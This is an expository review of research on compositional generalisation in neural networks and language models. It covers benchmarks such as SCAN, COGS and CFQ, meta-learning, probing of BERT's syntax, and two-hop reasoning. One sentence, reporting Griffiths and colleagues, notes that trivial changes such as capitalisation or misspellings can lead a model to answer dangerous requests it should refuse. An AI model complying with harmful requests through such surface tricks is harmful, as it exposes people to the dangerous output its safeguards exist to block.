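Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the best-known dataset of this kind. SCAN has 20,910 commands, built from 13 words, and the network must translate each one into a sequence of actions:

```
jump left                            LTURN JUMP
jump around right                    RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP
jump opposite left and walk thrice   LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK
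```

The rules behind SCAN are compositional. If $t$ is the translation, then

$$t(x\ \text{twice})=t(x)\,t(x),\qquad t(x\ \text{and}\ y)=t(x)\,t(y),\qquad t(x\ \text{after}\ y)=t(y)\,t(x).$$

So "walk twice after jump" becomes JUMP WALK WALK.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the standard choice for machine translation. These networks started from random weights and had no training data except SCAN. The best scores depended heavily on what the researchers held back:

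- With a random 80 percent of the commands in training and the rest in the test, the best network got 99.8 percent right.
- With commands of up to 22 actions in training and those of 24 to 48 actions in the test, the best score was 20.8 percent.
- With "jump" in training only as a one-word command, and commands such as "jump twice" in the test, the best score was 1.2 percent.

The random split is easier than it looks, because most of its new commands combine two halves that each occur in training. Stopping too early explains much, but not all, of the failure on the length split. When the researchers forced the best network to produce outputs of the right length, its score rose to 60.2 percent.

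The result for "jump" is the most striking, because the same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3 percent. The action LTURN also appears in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had plenty of evidence about how to use it, whereas JUMP appeared only as the translation of "jump". The effect is visible in the cosine similarity between hidden states, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The closest command to "run" was "look", with a similarity of 0.73, whereas the closest to "jump" was "run", with only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" didn't carry over to "jump".

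Lake and Baroni accepted that the test might be too opaque, because nothing in this training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, which any English speaker already knows. They therefore added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. With eight of these commands added, the network got 38.3 percent of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4 percent. It was learning gradually from examples, whereas a learner that had the rules would have needed only one or two.

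Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One that did well on "turn left" translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". A system that translated the two halves and then joined them would not get the harder command right and the easier one wrong. This error is better evidence of how the network translates commands than the overall score of about 90 percent.

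Success on SCAN was ambiguous too, because Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that the dataset does not always test the kind of generalisation its designers intended. They built a reversed version, in which the network has to recover the command from the actions. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

### COGS and CFQ

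SCAN covers a tiny piece of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to ordinary sentences by asking networks to translate them into logical forms. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes

$$\text{cat}(x_1)\ \text{AND}\ \text{smile.agent}(x_2,x_1),$$

which says that there is a cat and that it is the one who smiles. The numbers are the positions of the words, counting from zero.

COGS holds back 21 kinds of combination from training. Some put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. For instance, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". Others need a new structure. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. Clauses are nested at most two deep in training and three to twelve deep in the test.

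Kim and Linzen trained transformers and recurrent networks from scratch. The networks scored 96 to 99 percent on ordinary test sentences and 16 to 35 percent on combinations held back from training. Nearly all of their successes on these combinations involved new words in old structures, and accuracy on new structures was at or near zero. A transformer five times larger did no better. Increasing the training examples of each key word from one to 100 helped considerably, but only with new words in old structures.

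Some of this failure may come from the notation. The test requires a model to print a logical form in one exact format, so a model could combine the meanings correctly and still fail. *ReCOGS* (2023), a later revision of the test, challenges this requirement and identifies three incidental details of the format that strongly affect the scores. Kim and Linzen had checked one possible cause, the position numbers, since longer sentences need numbers that never occur in training. Only 0.5 percent of the wrong outputs for deeply nested sentences were correct apart from the numbers. In 90.3 percent, the network stopped too early, which looks like the length problem from SCAN again.

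In both datasets, the designers chose by hand which combinations to hold back. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues replaced this choice with a measurement in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019). Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions, many of them about films, each with a matching database query. They call the rules that generate a question its atoms, and the combinations of those rules its compounds. A test set can use the same atoms as the training set but combine them into different compounds. For example, the training set might contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", while the test set contains "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

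Let $p_k$ be the weighted share of compound $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The compound divergence is

$$D = 1-\sum_k p_k^{0.1}\,q_k^{0.9}.$$

$D$ is 0 when the training and test sets have the same mix of compounds and 1 when they have none in common. If there are only two compounds, which make up 90 and 10 percent of the training set and 10 and 90 percent of the test set, $D$ is about 0.15. It would be 0.40 with both exponents at 0.5, as Keysers and colleagues set them for atoms. Because the exponent on $p_k$ is small, how often a compound occurs in training matters little as long as it occurs at all, which is sensible if the aim is to test on new combinations.

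They then searched for splits in which the atoms were almost equally common on both sides but the compound divergence was as high as possible, around 0.7. Transformers and recurrent networks scored above 95 percent on random splits of CFQ and below 20 percent on these splits. Between these extremes, accuracy fell as divergence rose, and divergence predicted accuracy much better than differences in length did. The most common mistake was to leave something out. For "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name, the best system omitted "female".

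### How later models did

All these failures came from networks trained from scratch between 2017 and 2020. Pretrained language models soon did better on some splits. *On Conditional and Compositional Language Model Differentiable Prompting* (2023) reprints scores for T5, a 2019 Google language model that was trained further on SCAN. T5 scored 98.3 percent on the "jump" split but only 5.2 percent on the length split.

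In 2022 a model of the GPT-3 generation solved the length split as well. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 without any further training. With a plain prompt containing some worked examples, it scored 16.7 percent. They then had it break each command into smaller ones. From "look around right thrice and walk twice" it would produce

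```
look right
look around right
look around right thrice
walk twice
```

It translated these in order, with its earlier answers still in the prompt, and its score rose to 99.7 percent.

| Model | "Jump" split | Length split |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks, 2017 (best score on each) | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| T5 with further training on SCAN | 98.3% | 5.2% |
| code-davinci-002, plain prompt, 2022 | – | 16.7% |
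| code-davinci-002, least-to-most prompt, 2022 | about 99.7% | 99.7% |

The result depended heavily on the prompt. It contained eight examples of how to break commands into parts and another 14 that covered the meanings of all the words. The model also wrote its answers in a Python shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script then expanded. Zhou and colleagues call these expressions intermediate representations, and the term fits even in the compiler's sense, because another program reads them. The shorthand also keeps the outputs short, which must help on a split that tests length. The model could therefore follow a compositional procedure that people had laid out for it, but its performance with the plain prompt suggests that it did not yet do this unaided.

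The model still failed on just 13 test commands. In one, it correctly translated "run around right" as four repetitions of a turn and a run, but then applied "thrice" incorrectly, writing nine repetitions instead of twelve.

Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, extended the method to the other two datasets and reached 95 percent on the hard splits of CFQ and 99.2 percent on COGS. CFQ was more difficult because a phrase's translation can depend on the rest of the sentence, so their system had the language model parse the whole sentence first, then picked worked examples whose parse trees resembled parts of that sentence's tree. For COGS they used an equivalent notation without variables, so their score is not for the task that Kim and Linzen set in 2020. Specialised systems with more grammatical structure built in had already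 reached 99.7 percent on COGS. By 2022, then, low scores on these datasets were no longer evidence of a limit of neural networks in general, only of particular models and prompts.

### Training a network on many small languages

The prompting results depended on help at test time. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) instead provided the help during training, using a standard transformer and a method they called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC).

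In ordinary training on SCAN, "jump" always means the same thing. MLC instead trains the network on a long series of small tasks, called episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. A simplified episode might look like this:

```
dax        RED
wif        GREEN
lug        BLUE
dax fep    RED RED RED
lug fep    ?
```

The answer is BLUE BLUE BLUE, because "fep" here means "three times". In the next episode "fep" might be a colour, so memorising its meaning does not help. The network can do well only by working out what the words mean from the examples it is given. For the test, the researchers freeze its weights and give it a grammar it was not trained on.

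The researchers gave the same kind of task to 25 people, who studied 14 examples and then answered 10 queries. People gave the answer the grammar required 80.7 percent of the time. The network did so 82.4 percent of the time when the researchers sampled its answers according to their probabilities, and every time when they took its most probable answer. The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs.

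The network also made human-like errors. Like people, it sometimes treated every word as a colour, reading "lug fep" as BLUE followed by some other colour. But the researchers had deliberately mixed such errors into the training answers, at about the rate people made them, so the resemblance is less impressive than it sounds. A symbolic model given the correct grammar and the same kinds of error predicted people's answers to these queries about as well as the network did. The network had a clear advantage on a different task, in which 29 other people guessed what unknown instructions meant without seeing any examples. For that task, however, the researchers trained the network on some participants' guesses and tested it on the others', while the symbolic model relied on three fixed biases.

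MLC also brought error rates below 1 percent on several of the SCAN and COGS tests. The researchers trained it for these tests by repeatedly swapping the meanings of the words. They focused on new words and word combinations and left out new sentence structures, the part of COGS on which earlier networks did worst.

The main objection is that training teaches the network the skill that the test is meant to reveal. The grammar in a test episode is new, but it comes from the same source as the many grammars in training, so the test episodes may just be more of the same kind of data. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) raises this possibility about such methods in general. The network has learned how to learn languages of this type, but nothing yet shows that it could handle a different type.

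How damaging this is depends on what MLC is meant to explain. MLC successfully counters the claim that a standard network cannot be systematic, because its network has no symbolic machinery and no hand-designed internal representations. It does not fully explain how people become systematic, and Lake and Baroni say that they are modelling adult skills, not how adults acquired them. Children get a lot of practice at using new words, but nobody trains them on thousands of random grammars.

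Large language models may get something similar from ordinary text, where a document can introduce a name or a notation and then use it in new ways. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that the ability to combine newly introduced items appears in both networks with explicit meta-learning and language models trained on large amounts of text. It is less clear why predicting the next word should produce this ability, which was also far from reliable in 2023. According to *From Frege to chatGPT*, GPT-4 scored 58 percent in Lake and Baroni's study when they sorted the examples in its prompt by length.

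*Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends MLC from words to shapes. The network learns transformations of objects on a grid, such as moving or rotating them, and then has to carry out combinations it wasn't trained on. With only 5.7 million parameters, it did better than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini. It roughly matched an 8-billion-parameter model that had won the 2024 ARC Prize, a competition on grid puzzles. That model trains further on each new puzzle's examples before answering. So size isn't the most important factor on this task. But the grids have a fixed size, the transformations are few, and the general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2024 and early 2025.

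### What is new to a model trained on the web?

If a network is trained only on SCAN's "jump" split, its training data certainly did not include "jump twice". T5's 98.3 percent on this split is harder to interpret because the model's pretraining text must have contained "jump" in all sorts of sentences, including many where "walk" or "run" would fit equally well. The split withholds combinations like "jump twice" only from the last stage of training. SCAN has also been on the web since 2017, so newer models may have been trained on the test commands and their answers.

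Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage. To avoid it, they show the model every example, without holding any out for testing, and ask it to write a program that produces them all. They then check how well the program uses the structure of the data.

The task maps a string of four letters to a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each position in the string has two possible letters, so there are 16 inputs. Each letter controls four cells of the grid. In the simplest version, the first letter controls the top row, the second letter controls the next row, and so on. If A makes the top row `*..*`, then B makes it `.**.`.

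An ideal program needs only eight entries, one for each possible letter. An entry links one letter to four cells, so Xu and colleagues give it a size of 5, and the whole program has size $8\times 5=40$. A program that merely lists all 16 examples links four letters to 16 cells each time, which gives $16\times 20=320$. Every wrong output adds another 20. If the total is $L$, the score is

$$C = 100\times\frac{320-L}{280},$$

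which they limit to the range from 0 to 100. The ideal program gets 100 and the list gets 0. An otherwise ideal program with one wrong output has $L=60$ and gets about 93.

Most of the models tested came out between August 2024 and March 2025. When each letter controlled a row, o3-mini averaged 95.7 and GPT-4o scored 0. Shuffling which letter controlled which row cut o3-mini's score to 73.2. When each letter controlled a column, the best average was 30.4, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the four cells were scattered at random, no model averaged more than 10. The logic is the same in every version, and the examples always contain enough information to find it. But the models receive the grid as text, in which the cells of a row are next to each other and those of a column are not. These models had much more trouble finding a compositional rule when it did not follow the layout of the text.

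Poor programming does not seem to be the cause. When Xu and colleagues described the rules in plain words, models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families wrote a correct program at least 98 percent of the time, even for the scattered cells.

A more serious difficulty is that stating a rule is different from following it. When the researchers returned to a held-out test, with eight examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode answered every new input correctly in the row version, but it scored only 64.5 for writing the rules. Across models, the two measures were not significantly correlated. People show the same gap, since English speakers follow grammar rules that few of them could write down. A low score for writing rules therefore doesn't show that a model handles new inputs without rules, and a high score shows only that it can describe the data compositionally when asked.

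### The rise on ARC-AGI-2

Models have improved a great deal since most of these experiments, as scores on ARC-AGI-2 show. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of puzzles in March 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to another grid. The designers included puzzles that combine several interacting rules because reasoning models had done poorly on this kind. At launch, the best reasoning models scored in single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. In February 2026 Google reported a score of 77.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

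That is a large change in behaviour in less than a year. The foundation does not publish the puzzles used for the final scores, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain them. The weak results of early 2025 no longer describe current models, and neither do the comparisons in *Compositional-ARC* and in much of Xu and colleagues' study.

However, several different processes would produce the same score. A model might identify the separate rules and combine them. It might write out many candidate solutions and keep one that fits the example pairs. Or its developers might have trained it on a huge number of similar puzzles, in which case the objection to MLC would apply again on a larger scale. These processes would probably fail on different puzzles, but the score alone doesn't show which one produced it.

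### Behaviour and representations

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that the field has been answering a different question from the one Fodor and Pylyshyn asked. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about the structure of mental representations, whereas SCAN and its successors test behaviour, which other processes could also produce. In animal research, for example, some animals seemed to understand "same" and "different" because they could match one pair of identical shapes to another, but later experiments showed that certain animals were responding to how varied the items were, without comparing them.

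Vegner and colleagues also want researchers to say how much systematicity a test requires, using three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner with weak systematicity can handle new sentences as long as each word appears only in positions it had in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity covers words in new positions, and Phillips found it missing in the networks of his time. Vegner and colleagues suspect that SCAN's random split requires only weak systematicity, while the "jump" split tests for strong systematicity but without nested clauses. This would explain how the same networks could score 99.8 percent on the random split and 1.2 percent on the "jump" split.

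A model that fails a behavioural test may still have systematic representations. Another component may prevent the model from using them, or the scoring may hide them, as the notation in COGS perhaps did. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims about systematicity need evidence from inside the model, which seems right for claims about representations. Someone who only wants to know whether a translation system will handle new sentences can reasonably rely on a good behavioural test.

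In 2024, Kate McCurdy and colleagues surveyed researchers in the area and asked only about models' behaviour. They proposed that a model behaves compositionally if it tends to get a whole right whenever it gets the parts right. Most respondents accepted the definition, agreed that the models of the time had not solved the problem, and doubted that scale alone would solve it. Vegner and colleagues object that the definition ignores the model's training data, without which nobody can tell whether the model is recombining parts or repeating something familiar. That is true, but this information is usually missing for a model trained on most of the web. The definition gives researchers something they can measure without it, and studies of two-hop questions use much the same standard.

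Griffiths, Lake (who also worked on SCAN and MLC) and colleagues draw the boldest conclusion in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). They argue that networks now show compositionality comparable to people's when both are held to the same standards, and that this undermines the old argument that human behaviour is evidence of symbols in the mind. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have been in their training data. Even GPT-2, from 2019, mostly wrote sentences whose syntactic structure matched no sentence in its training set. The researchers admit that a change of capitalisation or a misspelling can still lead a model to answer a dangerous request it should refuse. But people are unsystematic too and, like language models, let their knowledge of the world interfere with judgements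 of logical validity.

On this view, logic and grammar describe the problems that minds have to solve, and networks are a better guide to how minds solve them. The argument works only if the networks have no symbol system inside, since Fodor and Pylyshyn always allowed that a network could implement one. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks might implement symbolic systems, or might be so different from them that psychologists should drop symbols altogether, but they expect the truth to lie in between. They agree with Vegner and colleagues that finding out requires examining the networks' hidden states and intervening on them.

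## Do language models build phrases from their parts?

Many processes can produce right answers on new sentences, so researchers have searched hidden states for the structures that a compositional process would need. They have found a good deal of grammar there, including something close to whole parse trees. Interventions show that BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, uses some of this grammar to predict words. The evidence about meaning is weaker. Hidden states distinguish phrases whose parts combine in different ways, but it is hard to tell whether a model worked out the difference from the parts or learned it phrase by phrase.

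### A parse tree in the word vectors

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method described below, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was" are adjacent, but it was the chef who had no food. In the tree, one link separates "chef" from "was", while "store" is four links away:

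```
was – chef – ran – to – store
```

We can rebuild a sentence's syntax tree from the number of links between each pair of words, because words at distance 1 are directly linked. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether the hidden states of BERT and of ELMo, an older recurrent model, contain these distances. Both models had learned from plain text, without any trees.

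A hidden state holds much besides syntax, so Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix $B$ that keeps only the relevant part. They measured the distance between two words as

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big),$$

which means subtracting one hidden state from the other, applying $B$, and adding up the squares of the resulting numbers. They then chose $B$ to minimise

$$\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\,\Big|$$

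over a set of sentences with known trees. Here $d_T$ is the number of links between two words and $|s|$ is the length of the sentence. Dividing by $|s|^2$ stops long sentences from dominating, since they have many more pairs of words.

The tree links "the" to "chef" and "chef" to "was". Suppose the hidden states of these three words are (1, 1, 6), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 5). The squared distance is 17 between "the" and "chef", 10 between "chef" and "was", and only 3 between "the" and "was", even though "the" and "was" are the farthest apart in the tree. If $B$ drops the third number, the squared distances become 1, 1 and 2, which equal the number of links between each pair of words.

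Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and there is a geometric reason to expect this. Suppose a word has three neighbours in the tree, each at distance 1 from the word and distance 2 from the other neighbours. With ordinary distances, every two neighbours would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three points. With squared distances, each link can have its own direction at right angles to the rest, so every tree fits if there are enough dimensions.

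To score the probe on new sentences, Hewitt and Manning joined up the words of each sentence using the links with the smallest total distance, and counted how many of the true links this recovered:

| Source of the vectors | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| ELMo's word vectors after one untrained layer | 59.8% |
| No vectors: each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
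| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% |

The untrained layer is the most informative comparison because it mixes information between words just as ELMo's first layer does, but with random weights. The 17-point difference between them therefore comes from what ELMo learned. The matrix needed no more than 64 to 128 output dimensions, while the hidden states of BERT-large have 1,024, so the tree is encoded in a fairly small part of the space.

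The scores leave out the direction and type of each link. Hewitt and Manning recovered direction with a second matrix, which gives longer vectors to words deeper in the tree. It found the top word of the sentence 90.1 percent of the time at layer 16 of BERT-large. The trees still contain odd mistakes. In one of the blog post's examples, the probe attached "the" to a verb, which no ordinary parser would do. But the subject and its verb stayed close together even when several other nouns stood between them.

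### The old pipeline in BERT

Older language software first labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, and only then worked on meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported the same order in BERT's layers. For each task they trained a series of probes. One had access only to the word vectors that enter the model, the next also to layer 1, the next also to layer 2, and so on. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the improvement in the score when layer $\ell$ becomes available. The "expected layer" for a task is then

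$$\frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell}\Delta_\ell}.$$

For example, if layer 1 adds 20 points, layer 2 adds 10 and layer 6 adds 10, the expected layer is (20 + 20 + 60) / 40 = 2.5.

Parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was roughly the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

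This order holds only on average. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified "Toronto" as a place, then reclassified it as an organisation (here, a sports team) after identifying it as the thing that someone "smoked". A designed pipeline usually can't revise an early decision.

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced these results but disputed the explanation. The relevant words are further apart in some tasks than in others, and the expected layer for several tasks rises with this distance. A task can therefore look more advanced just because the words it involves are further apart.

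Comparing tasks by their average layer can be misleading. Suppose finding a dependency takes 3 layers for short examples and 6 for long ones, while classifying a name takes 4 and 7. Dependencies take fewer layers at both lengths. But if 90 percent of the dependencies are long and 90 percent of the names are short, dependencies average 5.7 layers and names 4.3. Slobodkin and colleagues found a similar reversal between these two tasks in BERT.

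They could get 196 different rankings of seven tasks by varying the lengths separately for each task. That is a lot, but 5,040 rankings are possible, so length doesn't explain all of the order. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, went further and concluded that the evidence for a pipeline-like separation was inconclusive. They accept that BERT's organisation has a linguistic basis, but found stronger regularities when they considered each token's position as well as the layer.

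The order found in BERT may not hold in current language models. BERT learned to fill in blanked-out words and can use the words on both sides of a position. Another of Tenney and colleagues' examples begins "China today blacked out a CNN interview". The probes first labeled "today" as a date and, at later layers, labeled "China today" as the name of a television network. A model that generates text could not make this revision at the word "today", because it cannot use later words there, so it would have to resolve the ambiguity at a later position.

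### What a probe can learn by itself

A line of source code contains everything a compiler needs to build a syntax tree, but the tree doesn't exist until the compiler builds it. Similarly, a language model's hidden states may preserve the words of a sentence without representing its structure. A sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data could then learn to parse the sentence from those words, so its success wouldn't show that the model had parsed it.

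In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes can learn in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always have label 17 and "run" always label 4. No model could have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity.

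For parts of speech in ELMo's first layer, they found:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the neural network learned arbitrary labels nearly as well. In finding the word that each word depends on, such a network was slightly less accurate on the real links (92.3 percent) than on a control task in which every word had an arbitrary rule (93.0 percent). Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made the part-of-speech probe much more selective and barely affected its accuracy.

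Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe for parts of speech is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell words apart. This is another reason to be cautious about ranking tasks by layer.

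### Removing and altering grammar

A selective probe still shows only that information is available. To find out whether BERT uses it, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information from its hidden states in 2021 and observed how well it then predicted words. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted the direction it relied on. If $w$ is that direction, as a vector of length 1, the new state is

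$$h'=h-(h\cdot w)\,w.$$

For example, if $h=(3,4)$ and $w=(1,0)$, $h'=(0,4)$. They then trained another probe on the new states, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until linear probes performed no better than chance.

Removing information about parts of speech damaged BERT's predictions much more than removing the same number of random directions. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although probes could read that information well. So how easily a probe can read a property is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. This method can miss some of that dependence, since an earlier layer may have used the information before the researchers deleted it.

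Also in 2021, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues altered grammatical information instead of removing it. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" agrees with "skater", even though "officers" is closer. They blanked out such verbs and shifted BERT's hidden states there along directions that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside it. When they shifted a state towards "inside", BERT became more likely to predict the wrong verb form. This fits English grammar, because a verb inside that clause would agree with "officers". Directions they learned from one type of relative clause also worked to a considerable extent for other types.

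Supporting a claim about intermediate representations requires this kind of evidence, but this result covers only the boundary of one kind of clause in a small model. The structural probe recovers most of a tree but does not show that BERT uses that tree.

### From grammar to the meaning of a phrase

Besides structure, Montague's condition requires an operation that combines the meanings of the parts. *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (2026) makes a similar point about neural language models, and tries to explain how they could learn the link between grammatical structures and meanings from the statistics of text alone.

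Phrases with one adjective and one noun are a convenient place to look for such an operation. If something is a red car, it is a red vehicle. But a small elephant is not a small animal, and an alleged thief may not be a thief at all. All of these can be compositional if an adjective's meaning is a function that takes the noun's meaning as its input:

- red(N) = the things in N that are red
- small(N) = the things in N that are small compared with the rest of N

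If the average elephant weighs five tonnes, a three-tonne elephant belongs to small(elephant) but not to small(animal), because the average animal weighs far less than three tonnes.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what models answer about such phrases with what their hidden states contain. They used twelve models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and three tests:

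- AddOne tests whether a sentence with an added adjective still implies the original. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, whereas the arrest of an alleged thief doesn't imply the arrest of a thief.
- PLANE tests inferences such as the one from "red car" to "red vehicle".
- CompComb has 45 sets such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and the model has to choose the compound that is closer in meaning to the noun.

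The models' scores varied erratically with size and instruction training. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 78.0 on AddOne, but the version trained to follow instructions scored 18.0. On CompComb, the 7-billion-parameter model got 66.7 percent right and the 13-billion-parameter model only 45.9 percent. Yet linear probes for AddOne and PLANE did better than chance in all the models, usually best in the middle layers, and neither size nor instruction training changed the probes' accuracy much. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but do not reliably use it.

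The scores on PLANE suggest another problem. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33. The measure, F1, combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the true "yes" cases that it finds. If half the correct answers are "yes" and a model says "yes" every time, these shares are ½ and 1, which gives

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\tfrac12\times1}{\tfrac12+1}=\frac23.$$

For "no" its F1 is 0, and the average of its two F1 scores is 33.33 percent. So these models probably gave the same answer to every question. If so, they failed to do the task as posed, and we can learn little from their scores about how they combine an adjective with a noun.

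The internal evidence has weaknesses too. The probe for PLANE had the advantage of about 60,000 labelled training examples, which the prompted models lacked. It might do well by learning which adjectives usually go with "yes", as "red" does, and which with "no", as "small" does. A control task would help rule this out. For CompComb, the researchers checked whether the hidden state for "coat" was closer to the one for "trenchcoat" than to the one for "turncoat". A model that had learned "trenchcoat" as a single word would also pass this check. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between the hidden states and the answers, and suggest using activation patching to test for one.

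*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2025) looked at whole datasets instead of single phrases. If most of the variety in language comes from a few rules and a limited vocabulary, the hidden states of a model that has learned this might vary in relatively few ways.

There are two ways to count these dimensions. The points on a circle span a plane, so their linear dimension is 2. But a single number, the angle, identifies each point, so their nonlinear dimension is 1. Lee and colleagues found that the dimensionality of a model's hidden states reflects how compositional the data is, and that this relationship comes from linguistic features the model learns in training. They also found that nonlinear dimension was related to meaning and linear dimension to the surface form of the sentences. However, a count of dimensions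 cannot show which parts a model combined or how.

### Writing a formula and finding a person

Understanding a phrase can involve describing its structure or finding what it refers to. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) tested these two abilities separately. Each prompt described how six people were related as friends, enemies, parents and children, then asked about someone such as "Amber's parent's friend". The correct answer was a formula, friend(parent(amber)), in one version of the task and the person's name in the other.

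The five models, which came out between 2024 and April 2025, included GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Llama 3.3. They did better at writing formulas, while people did better at finding the person:

| | Formula | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| 32 people | 71.1% | 82.8% |

The people answered only questions with two relations, while the models' scores also cover questions with up to five. But the opposite pattern remained when the researchers compared people and models on the two-relation questions alone.

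Evelo and colleagues suggest that models are worse at finding referents because they learn from text and have little contact with the things words refer to. A simpler explanation is that finding a referent takes more work than writing an expression. To write friend(parent(amber)), a model only has to rearrange the words and add brackets, and it can ignore the list of relationships. To name the person, it must look up one relationship after another, and an error at any step can make the answer wrong.

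Some of the results support this explanation. The models' average accuracy over both tasks fell from 93.0 percent with two relations to 82.4 percent with five. The gap between the tasks was also smaller for a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning than for the ordinary version. Evelo and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness is fixable rather than built into the architecture.

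They also replaced all the names and relations with arbitrary letters, so that the answer to a formula question might be x(k(h)). The models' accuracy at finding the person then fell to 66.1 percent, compared with an average of about 94 percent in the other three conditions. The models struggled most when they had to both translate unfamiliar symbols and follow the relationships, but they still did far better than random guessing among six people.

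The study checked only the models' answers, so it does not show how the models reached them. Each prompt included an example worked step by step. To find the friend of Amber's enemy, a model could first write that Amber's enemy is Dana and then look up Dana's friend. A correct answer reached this way would not show that the model could identify Dana in its hidden states without writing her name.

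## Do language models compute intermediate results on the way to an answer?

"Who is the friend of Amber's enemy?" is a two-hop question. Its answer is $g(f(x))$, where $x$ is Amber, $f$ maps a person to their enemy, and $g$ maps a person to their friend. The enemy, $z=f(x)$, is the intermediate result. A model that answers without writing anything down might first compute $z$ in its hidden states, or it might go straight from $x$ to the answer, for instance because the two often occur together in its training text. Researchers have found signs of both in language models. The evidence that models compute intermediate results is fairly strong, because replacing one intermediate result with another in the hidden states often changes the answer to match. But models also get many two-hop questions wrong even when they answer each hop correctly on its own.

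### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked models of the GPT-3 family about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and measured how often the models failed to combine two facts they could state separately. They called this share of failures the compositionality gap. Suppose a model can say who wrote each of 50 books and when each writer was born, but can go from title to birth year for only 30 of the books. The gap is then 20 out of 50, or 40 percent.

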